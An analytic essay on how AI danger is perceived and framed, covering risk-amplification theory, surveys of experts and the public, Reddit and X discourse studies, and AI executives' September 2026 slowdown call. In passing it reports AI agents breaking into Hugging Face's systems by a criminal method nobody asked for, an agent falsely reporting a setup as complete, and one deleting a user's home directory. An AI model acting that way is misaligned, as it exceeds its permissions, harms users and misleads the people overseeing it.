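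The sequence starts with an event, such as an accident or a leaked report, which people treat as a signal of what might happen next. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause much more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because everybody understands trains, while the reactor accident suggests that the operators do not understand or control what they are running. News of the event then passes through what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification "stations", which include scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station picks out part of the message, interprets it and passes on a new version. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts argue in public, the story is dramatic, or the words call up strong images, as "mushroom clouds" does for nuclear power.

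People then fit the news to their values, discuss it with others and decide whether to ignore the risk or act on it. Their response has secondary effects, such as lost sales, new rules and distrust of similar technologies, which can start the sequence again. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but the whole nuclear industry faced stricter regulation and stronger public opposition afterward. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese then fell by over a quarter, and the French producers lost sales too.

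The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 can be followed through the same steps. Companies suffer computer intrusions all the time, but this one was a much more alarming signal because it suggested that an AI system might choose a criminal method nobody had asked for. Amodei then amplified the signal by comparing AI agents to a fanatical collective, while OpenAI weakened it by stressing the narrow goal of the test. By late September there had been public calls for a slowdown and a White House plan for an AI "czar". Nobody can say how much of this came from the break-in, since insiders had also been issuing warnings. Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations "in conscience" among the events with high signal value, because people may conclude that managers are hiding something. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic was an event of that type.

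Kasperson and colleagues used "amplification" for both increases and decreases in how seriously society takes a risk. Their examples of risks that society had played down included smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. Death statistics show roughly how far the public had underreacted to smoking. No such statistics can exist for human extinction, so the framework can describe how alarm about it spreads but can't be used to judge whether that alarm is too great or too small.

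Kasperson and colleagues called the framework "fledgling", and it is easier to apply after an alarm than before one. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills tested one part of it experimentally. They gave people balanced information about a high-dread or low-dread topic, had them pass it along a chain, and counted the positive and negative statements at each link. They concluded that dread helps explain the amplification. If that holds outside the laboratory, a story about an AI takeover should lose its reassuring details faster than a story about a faulty spreadsheet.

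### Do people side with their group?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their group and reject those that don't, which he calls cultural cognition. This can be sensible for the individual, because one voter's opinion of climate change has no measurable effect on the climate, but an opinion his group rejects may lose him friends. Kahan sorts people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. Someone who prizes free enterprise, for example, has a reason to doubt any danger whose obvious remedy is to regulate business.

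In 2009 Kahan and his colleagues reported an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which few Americans then knew much about. People who received almost no information about it held similar views whatever their values. Among people who read the same balanced account of its risks and benefits, those with individualist and hierarchical values moved towards seeing it as safe, and those with egalitarian and communitarian values moved towards seeing it as dangerous.

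Worry about AI is still common in both parties, though on Kahan's theory one might expect a wide split by now, because AI has had far more publicity than nanotechnology did. This may be because AI warnings don't clearly belong to either side. The remedy is often government regulation, which puts off individualists, but the danger comes from rich companies, which egalitarians distrust. It also threatens workers and children, whom both parties say they want to protect. Some of the loudest warnings come from the industry's own executives.

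The split may be starting now, since fear of extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. That fits cultural cognition, but liberals may also trust this administration less to keep AI under control. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some systems. People who trusted the government also favoured regulation, while people who trusted AI companies favoured it less. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI switched between the parties when the presidency did, so some of the party gap may depend on who is in power rather than on lasting values.

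### How far apart are AI experts and the public?

Compared with the public, the academics in Brauner and colleagues' survey rated the AI scenarios, on average, as more likely (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Their overall verdict was still slightly negative, at −4, against −20 for the public. Ratings differed greatly between scenarios.

| What AI does within ten years | Likelihood: experts, public | Personal risk: experts, public | Good or bad: experts, public |
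|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys many jobs | 57, 46 | 46, 49 | 3, −34 |
| Drives cars independently | 60, 69 | −11, 36 | 50, 4 |
| Knows everything about me | 35, 44 | 74, 61 | −63, −47 |
| Destroys humanity | −76, −20 | 31, 42 | −81, −43 |

The academics were much calmer than the public about driverless cars but more worried about AI that knows everything about them, so they were not simply more relaxed about technology. The last row shows that the two groups disagreed about the odds of extinction. The academics also rated the destruction of humanity as much worse than the public did, though it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans mind extinction less. The public's ratings probably stayed closer to the middle of the scale on most questions, perhaps because some people answered quickly, and this may also explain part of the gap in likelihood. The "experts" were a mixed group. The researchers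 recruited them through professional contacts and emails, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a much larger sample of 4,260 AI researchers, surveyed in the summer of 2024, with the British public in surveys from 2023. Thirty-six percent of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers. But both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 percent of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. This result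 and the weaker correlation in the German survey suggest that experts are more willing to see AI as both useful and dangerous.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 7 percent for jobs. They present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But the question measures which worry is foremost in someone's mind, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could still name misinformation because she sees it every day. Another 4 percent named alignment or control problems, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately from existential risk. The survey also took place two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

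### Why AI experts disagree with each other

AI experts also disagree about its largest dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. One group thought of AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which its owners could switch off if it misbehaved. The other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent and to develop drives such as self-preservation.

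Although their labels sound opposed, the two sides overlapped. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a doctor can think newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want colleagues to study it.

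Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Sixty-three percent of his respondents knew nothing about "instrumental convergence" or little more than its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

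These links are real but weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation may run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also had participants read either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings would probably have had more effect, though a short passage is a weak test.

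### Is the public misinformed?

Some AI researchers think the public worries too much, and O'Donovan and colleagues found this view more common among researchers who work for companies. The view is partly right. People do make factual mistakes about AI, and the affect heuristic can lead people who dislike chatbots to overestimate an unrelated danger. But mistakes can also make people worry too little. Some Americans who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 thought a program could do only what its programmers had told it to do.

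In the German survey, academic experts and the public gave the destruction of many jobs similar scores for likelihood and for risk, but the experts considered it slightly good overall and the public considered it clearly bad. Ignorance is a poor explanation for this disagreement, and better forecasts of automation wouldn't settle it, because the two groups already agreed on most of the forecast. Part of the difference may be that they expect AI to affect their own work differently. The experts gave AI threatening their own professional future a risk score of −13, and the public gave it +15. It is easier to welcome a change when it harms someone else, and a professor of machine learning can expect plenty of work from the technology that puts a translator out of business.

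The psychometric studies also support the public on this point. A skier may accept a considerable danger on the slopes and object to a much smaller one that a company imposes on her without asking. She estimates the deaths correctly but also cares about consent and fairness, which a calculation of probability times harm leaves out. Kasperson and colleagues likewise thought that technical assessments omit some legitimate public concerns.

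Some disagreements are about facts rather than values, such as whether AI is likely to kill everyone. If the public and the academics really do give different odds of that, they cannot both be right. The academics' greater knowledge is some reason to trust their estimates, but Field's respondents knew a lot about machine learning and still split into two camps. He also warns that expert surveys a few years old may already be out of date because AI is advancing quickly.

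People who blame misinformation usually recommend better public education. Education may well correct particular errors, but it might not make people less worried. Lee and colleagues (2024), whose work Brauner and colleagues cite, found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

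## How is AI danger framed in online discussion?

Unlike poll respondents, people who post online mostly choose their own subjects, so their posts give some indication of which AI dangers they think of unprompted and what words they use to describe them.

### What people write about

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, collected 1.39 million posts about AI from verified Twitter accounts, from 2018 to April 2023, and 371,312 English-language newspaper articles up to mid-2024. They also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI. A program placed every word at a point in an abstract space, with words used in similar ways close together, and then looked for clusters. The researchers labeled each cluster after reading its words. They called one Twitter cluster "Existential Risk" because it included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out", and another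 "Job Replacement" because it included "displaced", "wages" and "being replaced".

People combine these clusters to suit their purposes. For example, an entrepreneur promising a new industrial revolution and a critic warning about uncontrolled machines may both mention computer chips. Anthis and his co-authors identified three long-running arguments: whether to build AI from rules that experts write or let it learn from masses of data, whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Interviewees who engaged with the ethics of AI tended to stress its benefits or its risks, but seldom both.

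Reddit, a site of user-run forums, gives a better idea of how common each worry is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) used Google's Gemini model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model drew up 12 categories of harm from the posts and assigned each post to one or more. Of these posts, 45 percent expressed frustration, for instance with a subscription or a disrupted workflow. Another 16 percent concerned false or faulty output, and 14 percent concerned psychological distress, though a post could count in more than one category. Concentration of power came up too rarely to get its own category.

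The rules for choosing posts explain some of this. Rowe and her co-authors counted a hypothetical harm only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress, so a calm argument about extinction didn't count. They also left out general complaints about corporate policies, which probably removed some posts about greed. Most of the team worked at Google, which sells AI, though a list of half a million complaints about AI does little to promote the technology.

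*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) studied 230,576 Reddit posts written between November 2022 and June 2025. Crowd workers labelled a sample and a language model labelled the rest. Thirty-one percent of posts expressed trust in AI, 26 percent expressed distrust and 41 percent expressed neither. Trust was slightly more common than distrust throughout the period. Of the posts that expressed distrust, nearly nine in ten called AI unreliable, while about one in six suspected it of harmful intent.

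News coverage changed more sharply. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 200 news sentences containing language about danger from before ChatGPT's release with 200 from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. A second reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from stories about fraud and abuse, and mentions of vague threats roughly doubled.

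Yet Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, found a generally positive tone that grew more positive between late 2022 and late 2024. They examined 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about using chatbots for health. TikTok videos and Reddit posts were especially unlikely to mention risks. The two findings are compatible, because one study started with sentences about danger and the other with discussions of a useful product. The choice of which posts to count can affect the result as much as the wording of a poll question can.

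### Five competing frames

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI can have political consequences because they create coalitions and policy demands. Five frames are especially common in the dispute over AI danger, and their proponents differ in whom they blame and what they want done.

Some people frame AI danger as a risk of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of slowing AI down, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the passage. People who use this frame blame whoever is building the AI, even if the builders mean well. They want AI companies to stop, preferably all at once, because a company that stops alone leaves the work to its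 rivals. In March 2026, protesters marched on Anthropic's office in San Francisco as part of a campaign for each AI company to pause if all the others did.

**Corporate greed.** Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the underlying problem was "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives who have no guardrails". On this view, an AI system that obeyed every order would still be dangerous, because the billionaires would be giving the orders. The proposed remedy is for voters, workers and customers to organise to gain power over the companies.

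**Hype that hides a weak product.** In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them. A software engineer told Anthis and colleagues in 2023 that calling AI a coworker was "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. One Reddit user complained that an AI agent repeatedly reported a system as "fully set up" when part of it did not exist. In this framing, the sellers and anyone who repeats their claims are to blame, and the remedy is to test the product before believing in it or paying for it.

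**Lost livelihoods.** An Indian data scientist in the same interviews compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when Britain bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it and sold it back, and India's textile industry collapsed. He blamed the few companies and countries that were gaining power. Other people blame employers, sometimes with good reason, since Sam Altman has acknowledged that executives use AI as an excuse for layoffs they would have made anyway. Proposed remedies include retraining, union contracts and limits on replacing workers. The Hollywood writers' and actors' strike got enough press coverage to form its own cluster in the newspaper data.

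Some people frame AI as **a race that must be won**. They fear that a rival, usually China, will build the most powerful AI first, and they want to build faster, with fewer rules. Vice President Vance's complaint in Paris about safety "hand-wringing" is one example of this frame. They blame both the rival and people at home who want to slow down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" fuelled by "unaccountable dark money".

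One person can easily hold two or three of these views. McCoy, for example, treats lost jobs as a symptom of corporate power. The idea that AI is a weak product seems hardest to combine with the fear of extinction, but incompetent software can also be dangerous if people give it enough access. Another Reddit user returned to find that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory, which was both a product failure and, on a very small scale, a loss of control.

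### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about how powerful a product is. Suppose an advertising company boasts that its software can make anyone buy anything, and a critic warns that the software will destroy free will. The critic objects to the software but accepts the company's claim about its power, which nobody has checked. The company may not mind, since its clients have now heard from an opponent that the product works.

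Warnings of extinction are open to the same objection. Anthis and colleagues point out that a message such as "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can lose its second half as people pass it on, and the first half then excites investors. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) Their best-known example is Yudkowsky, a campaigner against fast AI development whom Altman described in 2023 as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They present this effect as plausible but did not measure how often it happens.

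*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses a longer version of the objection. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, and lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, so it distracts people from the harms AI is causing now. Each step assumes that the effect exists and that talk of extinction caused it. The paper finds both assumptions doubtful. Executives in other profit-making industries also push for self-regulation, and AI companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

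The term "criti-hype" is useful for claims that nobody has tested, but it is a poor answer to a claim that has been demonstrated. After the Hugging Face break-in, a critic who says that AI agents can hack into computers is describing something that happened. The objection also applies to much more than warnings of extinction, since anyone who predicts that AI will soon abolish most office jobs, or that whoever builds it first will dominate the world, accepts at least as much of the marketing.

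### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" is someone who wants it developed as fast as possible. The words are convenient, but they sort people into types instead of describing their opinions. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent might want outside experts to test new models. If her opponent calls her a doomer, she first has to explain that she doesn't think everyone is about to die, and the conversation may never get to the tests. A doctor who wants quicker approval for software that reads X-rays may have the same trouble if he is called an accelerationist, because readers may assume he opposes safety rules in general.

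Many people fit neither label. *Why They Disagree* (2025) took 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from interviews and used language models to sort them by topic and attitude. One speaker thought current risks came more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI being too capable. The models classified this view as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about safety and reliability. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) found notably little polarisation over AI on that social network, where a large proportion of users were neutral.

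People are much more hostile in forums devoted to arguing about AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. Four were general forums about AI, and the other 21 existed to support, oppose or debate it. The researchers removed deleted and very short posts, then used a language model to identify "toxic" ones, meaning posts rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Strong criticism of a company counted as toxic only if it was insulting.

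| Type of subreddit | Share of posts that were toxic | Whom or what the toxic posts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | 67.2% attacked people who oppose AI |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | 46.5% attacked people who support AI |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 4.4% | 67.5% attacked AI systems and companies |

The differences between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed forums could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these forums and the general ones is too large for that. The model missed about a fifth of the posts that human readers had called toxic. Online insults include "AI bros" for people who promote AI, "cogsuckers" for people attached to chatbots and "clankers" for the machines.

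In the 21 partisan and debating forums, the toxic share rose from 24.3 percent in 2023 to 30.3 percent in 2024 and then levelled off, even as the number of posts kept growing. In March 2025 a new ChatGPT image generator set off a controversy over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The number of posts rose by 141 percent but the toxic share barely moved, so newcomers were apparently about as toxic as regular posters.

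Several of the largest of these forums are about art. Only about 2 percent of the posts that Zhang and colleagues analysed from the 21 forums came from r/AIDangers, the one named for AI's dangers. Their results are therefore better evidence of how illustrators and users of image generators treat each other than of how people argue about extinction.

### What the platforms show people

A social media feed can show only a few of the available posts. Many platforms rank posts by how likely they are to attract likes, replies or shares. A post that gets few early reactions may disappear within minutes, while one that gets quick reactions reaches more people, some of whom also react and spread it further.

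*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) describes experiments on ranking that dealt with politics rather than AI. In 2022 Huszár and colleagues reported a large randomised experiment in which Twitter's personalised timeline amplified right-leaning political content more than left-leaning content in six of the seven countries they studied. An experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US presidential election found that ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and made users worse at judging social norms. People with chronological feeds saw much less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much. Earlier research by Brady and colleagues found that ranking by engagement tends to favour emotional content. Warnings that AI will kill everyone are emotional and often moral, so such ranking probably amplifies them too, but these experiments did not test that.

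In May 2026 Bose compared posts about AI by two groups of ten people on X, formerly Twitter. The first group were executives, investors and researchers, such as Altman, who stressed AI's benefits. The second, mostly journalists and technology critics, stressed its harm to workers. He gave each post one point per like, two per repost and one and a half per quotation. Across 763 posts, including some he found by keyword, the optimistic posts scored 4.18 times as high on average.

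The optimists also had about nine times as many followers. Bose tried to correct for this in a smaller set of 96 posts, which reduced their lead from 3.12 times to 2.69 times. But he divided by the logarithm of the follower count, which shrank the ninefold difference in followers to about 17 percent. Dividing by the follower count itself would put the labour side ahead by roughly three to one. Bose has a reason for using logarithms, since large accounts usually get fewer reactions per follower, but the size of the remaining advantage depends heavily on that choice. He found no such advantage on Reddit. The study does show that famous executives get far more attention on X than their critics do, though much of this may be due to their fame.

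Attention is also uneven within each side. The average optimistic post scored 4,169 points, but the median was only 172. A handful of very popular posts can therefore determine what "people on X" seem to be saying. Researchers may add to this effect, because Twitter's search tools have tended to return too many posts from highly active, well-connected users.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that YouTube videos about controversial and ethical questions, such as AI art, drew many comments, while privacy, job loss and misinformation had broader appeal. A ranking system that promotes videos with many comments would favour the controversial topics regardless of what most viewers care about.

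### What online data cannot show

The view count on a post such as Jacob Coxon's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic can include people who scrolled past it in half a second, and it doesn't measure whether those who read it believed him. Likes and shares are also hard to interpret, because people often share a post to make fun of it.

The people who post are also not a representative sample of the public. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, and many people with opinions about AI never post about it. A few people may write many of the posts. Some accounts are automated, and some creators are paid for what they say.

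Posts can also make people seem more divided than they are. Only 1 percent of the posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied expressed both trust and distrust, although about half of Americans gave Gallup a mixed verdict on AI. Their language model was bad at recognising mixed feelings, but the human readers also found few mixed posts. This is probably because people usually post about one experience at a time. If a student praises ChatGPT in one post for explaining physics and criticises it in another for inventing a source, a researcher who counts posts will record one positive post and one negative post, and miss that the student has mixed views.

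### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. They reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk and, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

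PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". It framed the violence as the problem, the attacker as the culprit, and peaceful campaigning as the remedy. The group may well have been horrified, but it also had a good deal to lose if the public came to associate warnings about AI with firebombs. Other campaigners had already faced this problem. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman later said he regretted the words.

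Many other internet users joked about the attack or celebrated it. A Reddit user admired anyone who could "pour a good cocktail in this weather". An Instagram user asked where to contribute to a bail fund. The technology journalist Brian Merchant thought people reacted this way because they saw billionaire AI executives as uniquely powerful and almost unaccountable. Transformer compared the reaction to the online admiration for Luigi Mangione after the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive, which was unrelated to AI.

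The suspect had apparently written about the end of humanity, but the people who cheered seemed to be thinking about rich men. Nobody knows how many people cheered. Transformer quotes only three comments, and ranking by engagement would push cruel jokes to the top. Some of the people who laughed may have had no opinion about AI.

Transformer nonetheless took the reaction as a sign of widespread frustration and suggested that safety campaigners build a broader movement around jobs, surveillance and data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a movement would end up dropping its demands about extinction. Safety campaigners and the people who joked about the attack are angry at the same companies but want different things from them. New taxes on billionaires might satisfy many of those who joked, but would do nothing about the danger that PauseAI was founded to prevent.

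## What do AI executives gain or lose by warning of danger?

When the head of an AI company says that AI could get out of control, the warning may attract investors and recruits, but it may also frighten customers and provoke lawmakers. People arguing about executives' motives tend to mention only the benefits or only the risks. It is more useful to ask what each supposed motive would lead an executive to do, and then check whether he did it. September 2026 is a good case to examine because several rival executives backed a slowdown on the same day.

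### The slowdown call

On 12 September, less than a week after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he feared this process could move too fast for anyone to control the result. His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

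Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that outsiders could check its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, so Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

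Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. In a post that Constantin (2026) quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wrote that to avoid superintelligence they only had "to agree not to build it". But he objected to what he saw as their request that the government suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and replace product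 liability (a maker's duty to pay for the harm its product does) with official approvals.

On Monday 14 September, President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speakerphone, and the audience heard Trump call AI dangers a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). The next day Huang appeared on the same stage as Amodei at Dreamforce, a business software conference in San Francisco. He advised the industry to "run as fast as you can". He also said that the country needed no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He argued that a company that doubted whether its product was safe should simply wait before releasing it.

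Monday was also investors' first chance to react. By late morning Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 3 percent and an index of chipmakers almost 6 percent, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that the split arose because chipmakers depend on other companies' spending on data centres. If progress slows, those companies can stop building and collect the profits from what they already own. Nvidia closed 3.3 percent down and its rival AMD 4 percent down, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Investors also faced expensive oil and rising interest rates that day, but those explain a general fall better than they explain why Alphabet rose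 while Nvidia fell.

On Friday 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argued that the executives had illegally agreed to slow down, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also claimed that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between such companies controlled its safety. The companies had not announced any halt to training, which is a difficulty for the plaintiffs. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," Luria told Roytburg.

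Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public at the time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but noted that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Albergotti's title, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), is harsher. Albergotti suggested that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slowdown could please investors by letting the companies spend less.

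### Danger as an advertisement

In October, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made one of the best cases for the marketing argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Companies that want valuations in the trillions have to persuade investors that they own the most powerful technology in history, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that could wipe out civilisation. Someone who believes AI could do that will also believe it can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. A warning can therefore be sincere, correct and good for business at the same time. Serazio accused nobody of lying and called the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", so his argument would still hold if Amodei were proven honest.

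If danger sells AI, companies should mention it in their advertising. But when Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies apparently think that customers want help with their work and would be put off by talk of extinction. Investors may respond to different messages, but the figure Anthropic reportedly planned to show them was a potential market of more than $30 trillion, which appeals to their interest in revenue and doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe.

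Share prices give only limited evidence of whether AI executives gain by warning of danger. If such warnings advertised the whole industry, Nvidia's shares should have risen on 14 September, but they fell. However, the executives had also called for a slowdown, and investors may have reacted only to that. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public share price. Alphabet and Amazon have both invested billions in Anthropic, and their shares moved in opposite directions that morning.

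One common reply to the argument that warnings are marketing is that most large technology companies have played the danger down. Asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was not something to worry about. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches people at most mental tasks. All three companies had AI to sell and were large advertisers, so if warnings were such good advertising, it is strange that they left them to a few smaller companies.

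Serazio could answer that Microsoft and Amazon already had large profits to show investors, while a young company that was losing money needed a more dramatic story. The reply to Serazio has also become weaker since September 2026, when Nadella told his staff in a memo that companies must take time to make AI safe. It is still strong in the case of Nvidia, which profits from AI's reputation for power as much as anybody and whose chief executive puts the chance of doom by 2030 at zero.

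Another reply is that the worry is older than the companies. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that researchers with no company to promote were giving the same warning years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the project seemed foolish and dangerous. They have a book to sell and a cause to promote, but they did not profit from OpenAI. This history is good evidence that nobody invented the fear to sell chatbots, though executives may still have found it useful once they had products to sell. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

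The supplement's main reply is that motives cannot settle whether the danger is real. This rebuts the argument that extinction is impossible because Altman is a salesman, but it does not rebut Serazio, who allows that the risks may be real.

Other critics do deny the danger. The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called the executives' united front "self-serving". According to Slashdot, he argues that language models are not the kind of AI that could threaten anyone, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down. He also argues that fast competition helps established companies, that warnings work as hype before share offerings, and that a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening. Burry has had money at stake too. In 2025 he disclosed bets against Nvidia and the data analysis company Palantir.

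Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, recalled that in 2019 Amodei was already calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full version for nine months, and its release did no great harm. That false alarm is a reason to examine new warnings carefully, but it is weak evidence about newer systems, because GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent for a page, while OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's computers.

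### Recruits, rules and reputation

A reputation for taking danger seriously helps a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down about the practice, and says other companies then become "much more interested" in it. If warnings help a company recruit, we would expect candidates to mention safety when they accept a job, and staff to object when the company seems to break its word. Amodei reports the first, and Coxon's resignation is an example of the second. Warnings therefore also create a risk for the company, because the idealists they attract are the employees most likely to denounce it.

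Regulatory capture would be worth more money. Rules often have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. A safety audit that costs $5 million hardly matters to a company with sales of $50 billion, but it could bankrupt one with sales of $10 million. A limit on the pace of progress can also help the leader by making it harder for rivals to overtake it.

A company seeking regulatory capture would support rules it already follows, resist rules that would change its own behaviour, and oppose exemptions for small competitors. Karpf sees the first of these at Anthropic. He argues that Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone the tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted, and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the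 plan easier for companies to accept, but their support is also weaker evidence of sincerity because they give up less.

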